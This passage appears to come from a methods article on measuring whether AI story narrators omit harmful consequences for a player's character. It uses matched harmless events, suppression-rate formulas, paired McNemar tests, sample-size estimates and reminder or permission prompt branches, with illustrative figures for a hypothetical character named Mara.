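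A closer parallel is prospective memory, which means remembering to do something at the right moment without a prompt. Zhang and colleagues base *TriggerBench* on this idea. Einstein and McDaniel (1990) studied prospective memory by giving people a task and also telling them to press a key whenever a particular word appeared. A narrator arguably has a harder job than those volunteers, who knew there was something to remember, because nobody tells the narrator at turn 12 that the arm will matter at turn 60.

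The diary conversations fit this explanation, since Luke showed the same kind of memory less often when the cue was weaker. When users asked something like "Do you remember X?", about half of the replies showed memory of the topic. When they only referred to it, as in "As I mentioned before", about a fifth did. There were only about ten direct questions, so the first figure is uncertain.

Shared wording is another important cue for language models. In most tests of long-context recall, the question repeats words from the sentence containing the answer. NoLiMa, a test by Modarressi and colleagues, removes this cue. For example, a question might be which character has been to Helsinki, when the only clue in the text is that someone lives next to a particular museum there. In *Tagging-Augmented Generation*, Pal, Hovsepian and colleagues (2025) ran NoLiMa on two models that are now old. Claude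 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy fell from 81% to 33% as the text grew from 250 to 32,000 tokens, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's fell from 95% to 46%.

These were direct questions, so asking may not be enough if the model has to work out the connection itself. The usual recall question about Mara is easier because it specifies the kind of fact to look for and uses words like "injuries" or "arm" that are close to those in turn 12.

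*TriggerBench* also supports this. In one kind of task, the user sets a rule and a later message tends to repeat words from it, as a coffee order would if the rule were "no coffee after noon". GPT-4o still gave about 90% of the reminders on these tasks at 100,000 tokens. The steep decline was in tasks where the two messages had almost no words in common.

Mara's two planted events differ in how many words they share with the scenes that test them. The river scene contains the ferryman and his boats, so it repeats the main words of the broken promise. The rope scene may share no important words with the fall from the bridge. An unbiased narrator could therefore remember the grudge and drop the fracture. A tester who saw that result would be wrong to conclude that the model will hurt Mara's reputation but not her body.

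### When leaving a fact out is a good reply

Some omissions in these studies were reasonable. In one request from Feng and colleagues, a user who enjoys quiet mornings with tea asks for a small gift that would make their mornings nicer. A reply suggesting a reading lamp would probably fail because it ignores the tea, although the user might be delighted with it. A low use rate on items like this partly reflects how many good answers leave the fact out.

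Bringing up an earlier topic can make a conversation worse. Sumida and colleagues found that when the chatbot Luke did this without a cue from the user, users took up the topic in only 19 of 64 cases. In eight sessions where the reminder came at a bad moment, satisfaction was about half a standard deviation below the user's own average. One user had just had a serious fight with his wife when Luke opened by asking about his "little superhero's day".

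The opposite held when users raised the subject themselves. In 48 such sessions, users were about 0.56 standard deviations more satisfied when the reply showed that Luke remembered. This is weak evidence that remembering caused the satisfaction, because Luke succeeded in only 11 of those sessions and the successes were not randomly assigned. The result fits the common-sense view that people want a companion to follow their references without reciting everything it knows.

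A narrator, too, can reasonably leave Mara's injured arm out of many scenes, but having her use both hands on the rope contradicts the story unless her arm has healed. A well-built narrative check should therefore produce fewer excusable omissions than a request for gift ideas does.

### How far the results carry over to role-play

There is some evidence of the same problem in role-play. Wang, You and colleagues (2026) argue in *Memory-Driven Role-Playing* that models often fail to apply what they know about a character unless something explicitly points them to it. They divide playing a character into four steps: staying grounded in the character's description, selecting the part that matters now, keeping within what the character could know, and turning the result into natural dialogue. A model could recall Mara's fracture and still fail at the second step by not selecting it, or at the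 fourth by writing a scene that doesn't show it.

However, the scores Wang and colleagues report don't clearly show that selection is the weak point. With a plain character description in English, Qwen3-8B scored 8.0 and 8.8 out of 10 on the two measures of selection, and 7.8 and 7.5 on the two measures of the final reply. The scales may not be strictly comparable. The model also had an easier task than finding one event in a long story, because the prompt contained the character description and recent dialogue. Wang and colleagues didn't pair each fact with a recall question.

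The gap may be smaller in narration than in the four main studies, for three reasons. A broken arm limits what Mara can do, whereas a user's taste in music only makes some replies a little better than others. Narrators usually write more than two sentences, so they have room to include a consequence. The best models also rarely contradict themselves when they write a story alone, as GPT-5's low error rate on ConStory-Bench suggests.

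Other features of role-play could make the gap larger. The narrator has to respond to the player, advance the plot and keep several characters consistent in the same reply. It also has dozens of earlier events to choose from. In Feng and colleagues' tests, little else competed with each fact, and they describe the gap they found as probably a lower bound.

Newer models may have a much smaller gap. In the study by Feng and colleagues, models used facts that users had stated outright at rates from about 20% for GPT-4o-mini to 82% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and GPT-5.2 rarely missed a needed reminder in *TriggerBench*. But GPT-5.5's results in the diary conversations suggest that progress on one kind of task doesn't carry over to all others, so testers can't assume that a narrator rarely leaves out facts it recalls just because the model is new. None of the four studies tested GPT-6 Sol or Claude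 Opus 5.5.

How much an omission says about softening depends on this rate. Let $b$ be the share of recalled events that a narrator leaves out for reasons unrelated to harm. Suppose that softening would also remove a share $k$ of the harmful events it would otherwise have shown. A softening narrator then omits a recalled harmful event with probability $b + (1-b)k$, and a narrator that doesn't soften omits it with probability $b$. The ratio between them,

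$$R = \frac{b + (1-b)k}{b},$$

shows how strongly one omission favours softening over ordinary unused memory.

Take $k = 0.5$, so that softening removes half of the harmful consequences. If the narrator drops half of all recalled events anyway, which is close to the result from MemReal-Bench, $R$ is $0.75/0.5 = 1.5$. A tester who gave softening a 50% chance should raise that only to 60% after seeing Mara climb the rope. If the narrator normally drops just 5%, $R$ is $0.525/0.05 = 10.5$, and the same climb should raise the tester's estimate to about 91%. The strength of the evidence from the same transcript therefore depends on how often the narrator drops recalled events anyway. To estimate that rate, $b$, the tester has to plant events that the narrator has no reason to avoid.

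## Comparing harmful events with matched harmless ones

To find out how often a narrator drops events it has no reason to avoid, the tester can give Mara a harmless problem that hinders the same climb. In one version, she breaks her left forearm at turn 12. In the other, she agrees at turn 12 to deliver a lute, and its owner straps the case to her left hand so that she can't put it down for eight weeks. Either way, she can't grip the rope with that hand at turn 60. If the narrator drops the lute case as often as the fracture, there is no sign that harm made a difference. If it drops the fracture more often, softening is a plausible explanation, provided the two events are otherwise alike.

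The tester writes both versions of turn 12 by hand and keeps every other turn the same, so each story yields one matched pair. Each version contains only one of the two events, because if both appeared together, a narrator might blame the splint for everything that hand can't do.

### What the two events should have in common

| Feature | Problem if it differs | How to match it |
|---|---|---|
| Position | The narrator may find a more recent event easier to use | Put both events at turn 12, followed by the same turns |
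| Length | A longer description gives the model more text to draw on | Use the same number of sentences and mention the left hand equally often |
| Vividness | A strange or painful event may stand out more | Have readers rate how memorable each event is |
| Relevance | The climb may depend on one event more than the other | Show readers a climb that ignores each event and compare how often they object |
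| Difficulty | One consequence may take more work to fit into the scene | Have other writers or another model narrate the climb straight after each event |

Equal recall rates are weak evidence that two events are equally memorable if the model recalls nearly everything.

Relevance includes how closely the later scene echoes the planted event. Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 gave 96.2% of the needed reminders on *TriggerBench* tasks with such an echo, compared with 57.4% on tasks without one, like the cello in the taxi. At 40,000 tokens, the figures were 90.2% and 31.5%. The two kinds of task differ in more than wording, but a tester whose later scenes echoed only the harmless events could see a 40% lower use rate for the harmful ones even if the model softened nothing. Both versions of turn 12 should therefore mention Mara's left hand and her grip, and neither should mention ropes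 or climbing.

Dramatic intensity is harder to match. The survey *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding* (2026) describes AI-written stories as clustering at positive emotion and low intensity. A narrator that tones down everything exciting will tone down a fall from a bridge more than a quiet agreement about a lute, even if it doesn't specifically avoid harming Mara. In *ANIMASK*, Zhang and colleagues scored a story's mood and the intensity of its plot separately, each on a seven-point scale. A tester can rate planted events the same way and look for pairs that differ in mood but not in intensity.

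A safer design uses four events. The dramatic harmless one could have a cheering crowd strap the lute case to Mara's hand as she runs for the last ferry. The quiet harmful one could have her wake up to find that an old injury has left the hand numb. Suppose the use rates are as follows (these figures, like all those for Mara's story in this section, are invented):

| | Harmful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
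| Dramatic | 30% | 35% |
| Quiet | 55% | 60% |

Within each row, the use rates for harmful and harmless events differ by only five points. Comparing only the dramatic injury with the quiet errand would make harm appear to halve the use rate, but most of that apparent softening comes from the AI toning down drama.

### A promise that Mara keeps

The natural match for the broken promise is a kept one, in which Mara returns the boat on time. But many narrators would write a friendly ferryman anyway. In a collection of science-fiction stories, *Evaluating LLM Story Generation through Large-scale Network Analysis of Social Structures* (2025) found more positive relationships between characters in model-written stories than in human-written ones. If the tester counts a warm greeting as evidence that the narrator used the kept promise, the harmless use rate will be too high.

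*ANIMASK* has a similar problem with personas. On three choices in four, the model acted within the range the character's personality allowed even when it wasn't given that personality. Zhang and colleagues could show that the persona changed the outcome on fewer than one choice in five, so most of the apparent obedience required no change in the model's behavior.

Running the river scene with no promise in the story gives the rate of friendly greetings to expect by default. Suppose the ferryman is friendly in 70% of those runs and in 88% of the runs where Mara kept her promise. If the promise makes a difference only in the runs that would otherwise have been unfriendly, its use rate is

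$$\frac{0.88 - 0.70}{1 - 0.70} = 0.60$$

This is the same correction as for guessing on yes/no recall questions. Giving the kept promise an effect that narrators rarely invent is better still. For example, if the ferryman promises free crossings in return, he should refuse her coins at turn 60, just as the ferryman she wronged should demand payment for his boat.

A free crossing is also a reward, and a narrator may favour rewards as well as avoid harm. To separate these effects, the tester can add a neutral version in which the ferryman mentions at turn 20 that he now lands his boats on the north bank. If the narrator uses the reward 60% of the time, the neutral fact 45% and the grudge 30%, only half of the 30-point difference between reward and grudge reflects reluctance to show harm.

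### Estimating how much harm suppresses

A simple model turns the comparison into a number. Let $u$ be the chance that a narrator uses a harmless event it can recall. Assume that a matched harmful event would have the same chance, except that its harmfulness suppresses it with probability $s$. The use rates are then

$$U_{\text{harmless}} = u, \qquad U_{\text{harmful}} = u(1-s)$$

and dividing the second by the first gives

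$$s = 1 - \frac{U_{\text{harmful}}}{U_{\text{harmless}}}$$

In the earlier notation for the strength of evidence from one omission, $b$ is $1-u$ and $k$ is $s$. A negative $s$ would mean that the narrator uses harmful events more readily than harmless ones.

In *ANIMASK*, Zhang and colleagues similarly split a character's behaviour into how strongly the persona calls for an action and how willing the model is to write it. They point out that watching the character act can't separate the two factors. A single use rate has the same problem. If a narrator shows 30% of the injuries it recalls, $u$ could be 0.30 with no suppression, or 0.60 with half of the injuries suppressed. The harmless events allow the tester to choose between these explanations.

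Suppose a tester plants 100 events of each kind, one matched pair in each of 100 stories, with these results:

| | Harmful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Planted | 100 | 100 |
| Recalled | 90 | 90 |
| Recalled and shown | 27 | 54 |
| Recalled but not shown | 63 | 36 |
| Use rate | 0.30 | 0.60 |

Here $s = 1 - 0.30/0.60 = 0.5$, so the narrator left out half of the harmful consequences it would otherwise have shown. It also left out 36 of the 90 harmless events, so we'd expect about 36 harmful omissions without any softening. There were 63, which is only 27 more than expected, or 43% of the total, and we can't tell from the comparison which 27 they are. The simple reading of the paired test would overcount by labeling all 63 as softening.

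Softening may have played a part in more than those 27 omissions. As *Redundant causation from a sufficient cause perspective* explains, epidemiologists distinguish excess cases, which would not have occurred without an exposure, from all cases in which the exposure was a cause. *Causal models in epidemiology* cites Greenland and Robins's 1988 finding that the usual methods estimate the first group and generally undercount the second. In Mara's case, if the narrator would suppress half of the 90 harmful events whether or not it was about to use them, suppression applies to 45. It would have left out 18 of those anyway, so softening could have contributed to 45 omissions while changing the outcome in only 27. The smaller number is the one that matters to a player, because that many more consequences would have appeared in the story without softening.

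With 90 recalled events of each kind, chance alone could produce a sizeable gap. If all the observations are independent, the 95% interval for the difference in use rates is

$$0.30 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.60 \times 0.40}{90} + \frac{0.30 \times 0.70}{90}}$$

or about 0.16 to 0.44. An interval for $s$ has to come from the ratio of the two rates. *Calculating confidence intervals for impact numbers* uses this approach for a similar quantity, the share of disease among exposed people that is due to the exposure. Here the ratio is 0.5, with an interval of about 0.35 to 0.72, so $s$ lies between about 0.28 and 0.65. This hypothetical tester has good evidence of a difference but can't say whether harm suppresses a third of the consequences or nearly two-thirds.

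### If injuries are harder to write in

The estimate depends heavily on assuming that $u$ is the same for both kinds of event. If injuries are harder to work into a scene, so that the narrator would use only 45% of them even with no reluctance to show harm, $s$ falls to $1 - 0.30/0.45 = 0.33$. If the narrator would use only 30%, $s$ is zero, and the whole difference comes from that difficulty.

In tests by Feng and colleagues, GPT-4o's rate of use was 18.5% for health facts and 39.3% for neutral ones. Applying the formula to these rates gives $s = 0.53$, but the difference may arise simply because health facts take more reasoning to apply.

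As when checking new test items, the narrator under test can't be the judge of difficulty. One alternative is a narrator trained not to spare the player. AI Dungeon describes its model Wayfarer Small 2 as focused on "combat, injury, high stakes and harsh consequences". Suppose it shows 60% of the harmless events and 45% of the harmful ones, a ratio of 0.75. If that ratio reflects only difficulty, the tester can divide the first narrator's ratio by it:

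$$s = 1 - \frac{0.50}{0.75} = 0.33$$

But a model tuned to hurt people may show injuries more readily than a neutral narrator would. If Wayfarer's ratio were 0.90 when a neutral narrator's would be 0.75, the corrected $s$ would be 0.44, which is too high. The two models may also have difficulty with different scenes. Skilled human writers would probably be a better but more expensive comparison. The tester may have to report $s$ for several plausible values of $u$.

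It also helps to use several harmless events, such as Mara carrying a falcon on her left fist or holding a lantern that must stay level. If the broken arm appears much less often than any of these, the result doesn't depend on anything peculiar to lutes.

The harmless events can also test the method itself. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a way to detect changes in models' behaviour, and includes a comparison with no true effect and others with a known effect. To make a comparison with no true effect, a tester could treat the falcon as the harmful event and compare it with the lute. If that gives an $s$ of 0.2, the matching is poor or the sample is too small, and an $s$ of 0.2 for injuries is weak evidence of softening. To create a known effect, the tester could instruct a narrator to spare Mara from lasting injuries. If $s$ doesn't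 rise, the test probably can't detect softening.

The same paper sets in advance how small a difference must be to count as negligible. A tester could likewise decide beforehand that an $s$ between −0.1 and 0.1 is negligible, and conclude that a narrator doesn't soften only if the whole interval falls inside that range. An interval from −0.2 to 0.5 includes zero but is also consistent with harm suppressing half of the consequences.

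Before any of these calculations, the tester should correct both use rates for judge error, which may differ between injuries and lute cases.

### Counting only the events the model recalls

Excluding unrecalled events keeps forgetting from looking like softening, but it can also hide softening. Suppose the model has 90 of the harmful events available and omits 63 from the narration. When asked, it won't report 20 of those 63, perhaps because it avoids injuries in its answers too. The tester would then count only 70 events as recalled, and 27 of them appear in the narration. The use rate rises from 0.30 to 0.39 and $s$ falls from 0.50 to 0.36, although the narrator treats Mara's injuries the same way as before.

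Different recall rates can also make the two groups of events harder to compare. If the model recalls 90 harmless events but only the 50 most striking harmful ones, the recalled harmful events are mostly easy to use, and $s$ will probably be too low.

Memory systems can create such differences. *MemEmo* found that they handle emotional information poorly, which could make harmful events harder to recall. By contrast, *Agentic Large Language Models* describes a memory model called NEVER, which imitates human memory by giving negative memories higher importance scores when it stores them. A narrator with that system might have the fracture in its context more often than the lute case, which could hide a reluctance to use the fracture.

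To check for these problems, the tester should also report how many of all the planted events the narration shows, whether or not the model recalls them. In the example with 20 unreported injuries, the narration still shows 27 of 100 harmful events and 54 of 100 harmless ones, a ratio of one half. This estimate can't replace the main one because it mixes forgetting with softening, but if the two estimates differ, the recall questions are affecting the result. For the same reason, the tester should report the recall rates for harmful and harmless events side by side.

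### Testing the pairs

Because each story has a harmful and a harmless version, the tester can compare the two results story by story. A plot with many distractions may make the narrator drop both events, while a simple one may bring out both. Pairing removes some of this variation. Suppose the model recalled both events in the same 90 stories, with these results:

| | Lute case shown | Lute case not shown |
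|---|---|---|
| **Fracture shown** | 20 | 7 |
| **Fracture not shown** | 34 | 29 |

The 49 stories in which the narrator showed both events or neither don't favour either kind of event. McNemar's test, a standard test for yes/no results in matched pairs, uses only the other 41. If harm made no difference, these should split about evenly. With $x$ as the number of stories that show only the harmless event and $y$ as the number that show only the harmful one,

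$$z = \frac{x - y}{\sqrt{x + y}} = \frac{34 - 7}{\sqrt{41}} = 4.2$$

A value this far from zero would occur by chance less than once in 1,000 tests. The paired interval for the difference is about 0.18 to 0.42, only slightly narrower than the earlier one because results within a story are weakly related.

The version of the McNemar test matters in a small pilot. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, compared five versions and advise against the exact conditional test, which many people use for small samples. Its false-alarm rate stayed below 4% in every scenario they tried, although the test allows up to 5%, and this makes it more likely to miss real differences. They prefer the mid-p version, which subtracts the probability of the observed split from the exact p-value and never exceeded the 5% limit across 9,595 scenarios. If eight stories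 in a pilot show only one of the two events, and seven of those show the lute case, the exact test gives $p = 0.070$ and the mid-p test gives $p = 0.039$.

McNemar's test assumes that the pairs are independent, but they aren't if the tester plants several in each story to save money. A narrator may show every injury in a story it has made grim and none in one it has turned into a comedy.

In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) reports that the standard error on a reading test with many questions about each passage was three times as large once he accounted for questions sharing a passage. For Mara's narrator, suppose the 90 recalled pairs came from ten stories with nine pairs each, and the differences within a story had a correlation of 0.2. The variance would grow by a factor of $1 + (9-1) \times 0.2 = 2.6$, and the interval would widen from 0.18–0.42 to about 0.10–0.50. Even the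 wider interval is somewhat too narrow, because there are only ten stories.

The simplest way to allow for this is to calculate one difference per story and analyse those differences. The tester can also resample whole stories many times and see how much the result varies, as *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* does with whole questions and all their paraphrases. Another option is a mixed-effects model, which estimates how much stories differ from one another. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) notes that such a model assumes one typical level of similarity within every group, while Miller's formula does not, and suggests comparing the two as a check.

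There is also an adjusted McNemar test, developed by Durkalski and colleagues. *Reliability of Family Proxy Data for Studies of Malignant Mesothelioma* used it because each patient and relative in the study answered several questions. For story $k$, let $d_k$ be the number of pairs that show only the harmless event, minus the number that show only the harmful one, divided by the number of pairs in that story. The test statistic is

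$$\chi^2 = \frac{\left(\sum_k d_k\right)^2}{\sum_k d_k^2}$$

If the whole difference comes from one story, this statistic equals 1, however many pairs that story contains. Significance at the 5% level requires 3.84, so one unusually gentle story can't produce a finding of softening.

### How many stories to run

The number of pairs needed depends on the size of the difference, $\delta$, and on the share of pairs, $D$, in which the narrator shows only one of the two events. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% level, Miller's formula becomes

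$$n \approx (1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times \frac{D - \delta^2}{\delta^2}$$

With $\delta = 0.30$ and $D = 0.46$, as in the example, about 32 pairs are enough. A 10-point difference with $D = 0.40$ requires just over 300 pairs. If one pair in ten drops out because the model can't recall both events, the tester has to start with about 340. A pilot can give a rough value for $D$.

Running each version several times and averaging the results also helps. In an example by Miller, two runs per question reduce the variance by a third and four reduce it by half, but no number of runs reduces it by more than two-thirds. The remaining variance comes from which questions, or here which stories, the tester happened to choose. Repeated runs of one story don't count as new stories. Miller advises against lowering the temperature to get steadier results, because this changes the model's behaviour and can turn a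 narrator that shows the fracture 60% of the time into one that always shows it.

When a tester compares several narrators, one comparison may look significant by luck, since five narrators make ten possible pairs. *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean* tested five models on the same 100 orthodontic items, using an overall test first and then, where relevant, pairwise McNemar tests corrected for the number of comparisons. The software library *evalci* (2026) applies such corrections to every comparison, including any the user might prefer not to report, and also handles related observations and sample-size calculations. A significant result for one narrator and a non-significant one for another don't establish that the first softens more. To test that, the tester has to directly compare the two narrators' differences between harmful and harmless events.

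### More serious injuries

If a narrator responds to harm, we might expect $s$ to rise as the harm gets worse. A tester can check this by varying the injury while keeping its effect on the climb the same. A badly burned palm, a broken forearm and a lost hand would all keep Mara from gripping the rope with her left hand. Each injury needs its own harmless match, because a lost hand is harder to overlook than a burn. The match for the lost hand is a lute case chained to Mara's wrist, which is also hard to overlook.

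| Injury | Harmful use rate | Harmless use rate | $s$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burned palm | 54% | 60% | 0.10 |
| Broken forearm | 30% | 60% | 0.50 |
| Lost hand | 36% | 80% | 0.55 |

The harmless matches suggest that the narrator was not more willing to show the lost hand than the fracture, though a tester who looked only at the harmful events might think so.

The increase doesn't have to be steady. In the role-play scores from Yi and colleagues, most of the drop came at the step from flawed to selfish characters, and its size ranged from 0.24 points for DeepSeek-V3.1 with reasoning to 0.65 for Qwen3-Max. Those scores compare characters' morals rather than injuries, but they are a reason to estimate $s$ separately at each level before fitting a straight line. A steady rise would support softening, but it could also mean that the matching gets worse as the injuries become more extreme. Detecting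 a change in the gap from one level to another takes about twice as many pairs at each level as detecting a gap of the same size at one level.

### Harm to Mara and harm to others

AI Dungeon players complain that models are too nice, which could reflect a reluctance to show anyone getting hurt or a particular reluctance to disappoint the player. To tell these apart, the tester can have the same two events happen to Tobin, a companion the narrator controls. At turn 60, the player asks Tobin to climb the rope instead.

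| Character | Harmful use rate | Harmless use rate | $s$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mara, the player's character | 30% | 60% | 0.50 |
| Tobin, a companion | 40% | 50% | 0.20 |

In this example, the narrator suppresses Mara's injuries much more than Tobin's, which suggests it is protecting the player. Similar values of $s$ for the two characters would suggest a general reluctance to show harm.

Tobin needs his own harmless match because narrators may treat the player's character, Mara, differently for reasons unrelated to harm. Some leave Mara's actions to the player, and AI Dungeon reports that users like Wayfarer Small for not deciding what their characters do. A narrator that avoids describing Mara's movements may omit both her splint and her lute case. Her harmless use rate would then be low too, so the tester wouldn't mistake the omitted splint for softening.

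There is some indirect evidence that models treat users differently from third parties. In *When Truth Is Overridden*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) gave seven small, older models exam questions along with a wrong opinion. The models agreed with the opinion more often when the prompt used "I believe" than when it used "They believe". But agreeing with a user's answer is very different from sparing a user's character from harm.

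The broken promise complicates the comparison because Mara wrongs the ferryman but is also penalized when he refuses to carry her. If he is friendly at turn 60, the narrator could have played down either the harm to him or the penalty for her. In a second version, Tobin breaks the promise, and the ferryman refuses to carry him but still carries Mara. This keeps the wrong to the ferryman the same but removes the penalty for the player's character.

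## Using reminders and permission to find what blocks a consequence

Comparing Mara's fracture with the lute case can show that a narrator drops injuries unusually often, but not what would have brought a missing injury back. To find that out, the tester can change the prompt just before the rope scene and see which change makes the fracture reappear.

### Four versions of the rope scene

The tester copies the conversation at turn 59 and runs the climb in four branches. The player's message is the same in each, and only a short note to the narrator differs.

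| Branch | Note to the narrator |
|---|---|
| No change | None |
| Reminder | "Mara's left forearm is broken." |
| Permission | "Lasting harm and failure are welcome in this story." |
| Both | Both sentences |

The reminder is neutral because it states the fact with no mention of climbing and no request. The permission doesn't mention any event, so a narrator that has forgotten turn 12 can't learn about the fracture from it.

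If the narrator has forgotten the fracture, or has it in context but doesn't connect it with climbing, the reminder should bring it back, while permission alone shouldn't. If the narrator is softening, permission should help and the reminder should do little, because the narrator already has the information. A scene with both problems will need both notes. Some omissions will remain even with both, perhaps because the narrator is focused on a fight on the ledge.

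The recall question can distinguish forgetting from a failure to notice, which the reminder can't do alone. If the model reports the fracture when asked about the same text, and the reminder still makes a difference, the model had failed to notice the fracture's relevance rather than forgotten it.

The notes should go in the same place in every branch, and not in the player's message. AI Dungeon ranks stored memories by their relevance to the player's latest action, so a reminder typed there might also retrieve the record of Mara's fall, and the tester couldn't tell whether the reminder or the record had helped. The Author's Note, a field for short guidance, is safer because the memory search doesn't use it, though it sits just before the latest action in the prompt. In a small context window, a note also leaves less room for the story, so the no-change branch should include a filler sentence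 of similar length, perhaps about the colour of Mara's boots.

Suppose two narrators produce these results for harmful events that they can recall (all the figures for Mara's story in this section are invented):

| Harmful events shown | No change | Reminder | Permission | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrator A | 30% | 38% | 55% | 62% |
| Narrator B | 30% | 58% | 33% | 62% |

Without the notes, Narrators A and B look the same. For Narrator A, permission adds 25 points and the reminder adds only 8, which supports softening as the explanation. For Narrator B, the reminder adds 28 points and permission adds 3, which supports a failure to notice.

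A simple model turns these rates into estimates. Suppose a narrator shows an injury only if it connects the injury with the scene (probability $a$), doesn't suppress it because it is harmful ($w$), and manages to fit it into the reply ($f$). If the reminder raises $a$ to 1 and permission raises $w$ to 1, the four branches should give

$$P_{\text{none}} = awf, \quad P_{\text{reminder}} = wf, \quad P_{\text{permission}} = af, \quad P_{\text{both}} = f$$

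For Narrator A, $w = 0.38/0.62 = 0.61$ and $a = 0.55/0.62 = 0.89$, so harm blocks about 39% of the injuries that reach that step, while only 11% go unnoticed. For Narrator B, $w = 0.94$ and $a = 0.53$, so nearly half go unnoticed.

The model also predicts the no-change rate, because $awf$ equals $P_{\text{reminder}} \times P_{\text{permission}} / P_{\text{both}}$. This gives 34% for Narrator A and 31% for Narrator B, and the observed rate was 30% for each. With 100 stories, chance could easily produce a four-point difference. A prediction far above the observed rate would suggest that one of the notes has both effects. For example, permission might also make the narrator look back for injuries.

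Even with both notes, each narrator leaves out 38% of the injuries. If the notes worked fully, neither softening nor a failure to notice explains these omissions, and the tester shouldn't attribute them to either.

The most useful comparison is between the reminder and permission branches, which differ by 17 points for Narrator A. If 40% of stories show the injury in only one of those two branches, about 100 stories are needed to detect this difference, according to the sample-size formula used for the matched pairs.

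### Does permission just draw attention to old injuries?

Permission might also act as a reminder. The words "lasting harm" could prompt the narrator to check the story for injuries that should have lasted, so a narrator that had only overlooked the fracture would produce the same results as Narrator A.

Adding a fifth branch with a plain continuity instruction, "Keep details consistent", helps to test this, because the instruction directs attention to earlier events without mentioning harm. It also helps to give the permission in the harmless version of the story, where the permission shouldn't make the lute case appear more often.

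| | No change | Continuity instruction | Permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| **If permission reduces softening** | | | |
| Fracture shown | 30% | 34% | 55% |
| Lute case shown | 56% | 60% | 57% |
| **If permission draws attention** | | | |
| Fracture shown | 30% | 52% | 55% |
| Lute case shown | 56% | 76% | 78% |

In the upper half of the table, permission nearly closes the gap between the fracture and the lute case, while the continuity instruction hardly changes it. In the lower half, the continuity instruction helps the fracture case almost as much as permission does, and both help the lute case too. With results like those in the lower half, the permission branch would give the tester no good evidence of softening.

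Permission mentions harm, so it could draw attention to injuries in particular and leave the lute case unaffected. The earlier checks don't rule this out. A note such as "This story has included both injuries and celebrations" raises the subject without inviting more harm. If the note brings back as many fractures as permission does, attention to the subject is probably enough to explain the result.

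The narrator might also take the permission as a request to hurt someone. The tester can check by giving the same permission in the resolved version of the story, where Mara's arm has healed. If her left hand now fails there too, the permission is making misfortune more likely in general, and that explains part of the apparent repair.

*TriggerBench* contains the nearest published test of permission. Zhang and colleagues told GPT-4o to remind users of earlier facts at the slightest hint of relevance and not to worry about being annoying. In a sample of 260 tasks, necessary reminders rose from 60% to 88%, and from 19% to 65% when the user was also asking for something else. But GPT-4o correctly stayed silent less often, with the rate falling from 88% to 53%. The instruction made GPT-4o more likely to speak up but no better at judging when it should. If unnecessary reminders are counted as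 false alarms, d-prime went from about 1.4 to 1.3 when the user wasn't asking for something else.

The opposite instruction, a warning that false alarms carried a heavy penalty, raised GPT-5.2's correct silences from 42% to 55% and cut its reminders during other requests from 92% to 57%. A narrator's opening instructions could similarly suppress consequences. If a service tells its model to avoid upsetting the player, the model may omit a fracture even if it has no general tendency to soften. The tester should therefore read those instructions before attributing the omission to training.

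An instruction can also raise the score by changing how replies sound. Sumida and colleagues added a line to the diary companion's prompt telling it to answer references to earlier conversations with one or two specific details. With the whole history in context, the share of replies that seemed to show memory rose from 21.9% to 32.9%. With only a summary, it rose from 24.7% to 41.1%.

They attribute much of this improvement to the judge, which seems to give credit for phrases like "As you mentioned". They also say that the summary contained no earlier facts to use, but this is overstated. The model could answer 45% of direct questions from the summary, so some of the improvement may be real. Still, a narrator told to keep details consistent could similarly write "remembering all she had been through, Mara reached for the rope" and then have her climb with both hands. That is a reason to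 score whether her left hand is unable to grip, and to run every instruction in a copy of the story where the fall never happened.

### When the narrator takes a reminder as a request

If the tester mentions a broken arm just before a climb, a cooperative narrator will probably include it in the scene, since it may take the reminder as a request even if it isn't phrased as one. A softening narrator might therefore comply, and the tester would wrongly conclude that it had failed to notice the injury.

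Some evidence from assistants supports this worry. In tests of over-personalised replies, Hu and colleagues found that models paid more attention to stored memories, even irrelevant ones, than to the user's question. *PersonaMem-v3* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 similarly tended to treat everything in a written memory of the user, including sensitive facts, as safe to bring up.

This makes Narrator B's results harder to interpret than Narrator A's. Narrator A shows only 38% of the injuries even with a reminder that it could take as a request, so something other than inattention is evidently blocking the rest. Narrator B may have overlooked the fracture, or it may have avoided using it until it took the reminder as a request.

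If Narrator B shows the lute case 32% of the time without a reminder and 60% with one, it overlooks both injuries and errands. If it shows the lute case 56% of the time without a reminder, something about the fracture was keeping it from showing that injury, and the reminder may have overridden a tendency to avoid showing harm.

The tester can also make the reminder look less like a request by placing it in a list of five facts about Mara, along with her lantern, her debts and the contents of her pack. The tester can also try a scene in which her arm doesn't matter, such as one where she listens at a door. If the narrator describes her splint there only after a reminder, it is treating the reminder as a request to mention the arm.

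### Experiments that locate the failure

No published study appears to have run these four branches on role-play, but in several, researchers gave an assistant or companion a missing fact to see whether its reply improved.

In the largest of these experiments, Feng and colleagues took 722 cases in which GPT-4o-mini, using the memory system Mem0, had answered a direct question about a user correctly but ignored the fact in its behaviour. They first added the original piece of conversation to the prompt. If the reply improved, they classed the case as a retrieval failure, meaning that the memory system hadn't supplied the right text. If it didn't, they tried the bare fact, such as "This user has a pollen allergy". If the reply improved then, they classed the case as a comprehension failure, because the model had the conversation but hadn't extracted the fact from it. If even the bare fact made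 no difference, they classed it as an application failure.

| How the user had expressed the fact | Cases | Retrieval | Comprehension | Application |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated outright | 273 | 48.7% | 34.8% | 16.5% |
| Mentioned in passing | 168 | 11.3% | 69.6% | 19.0% |
| Only implied | 281 | 24.9% | 60.9% | 14.2% |
| All | 722 | 30.7% | 53.0% | 16.2% |

One insertion or the other repaired about 84% of the failures. Inserting the bare fact works much like the reminder about Mara's arm and has the same weakness. GPT-4o-mini may have taken the fact as an instruction to mention the allergy, so some of what the paper calls comprehension could be obedience to that instruction.

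A tester can apply the two steps by pasting the paragraph from turn 12 into one branch and the one-line reminder into another. If the paragraph is enough, the narrator probably didn't have it. If only the one-line reminder works, the narrator had trouble inferring the lasting injury from the description of the fall. The tester should run every branch on all the stories, including those in which the narrator showed the fracture without help, because some scenes chosen for failing once will succeed on a second try without help.

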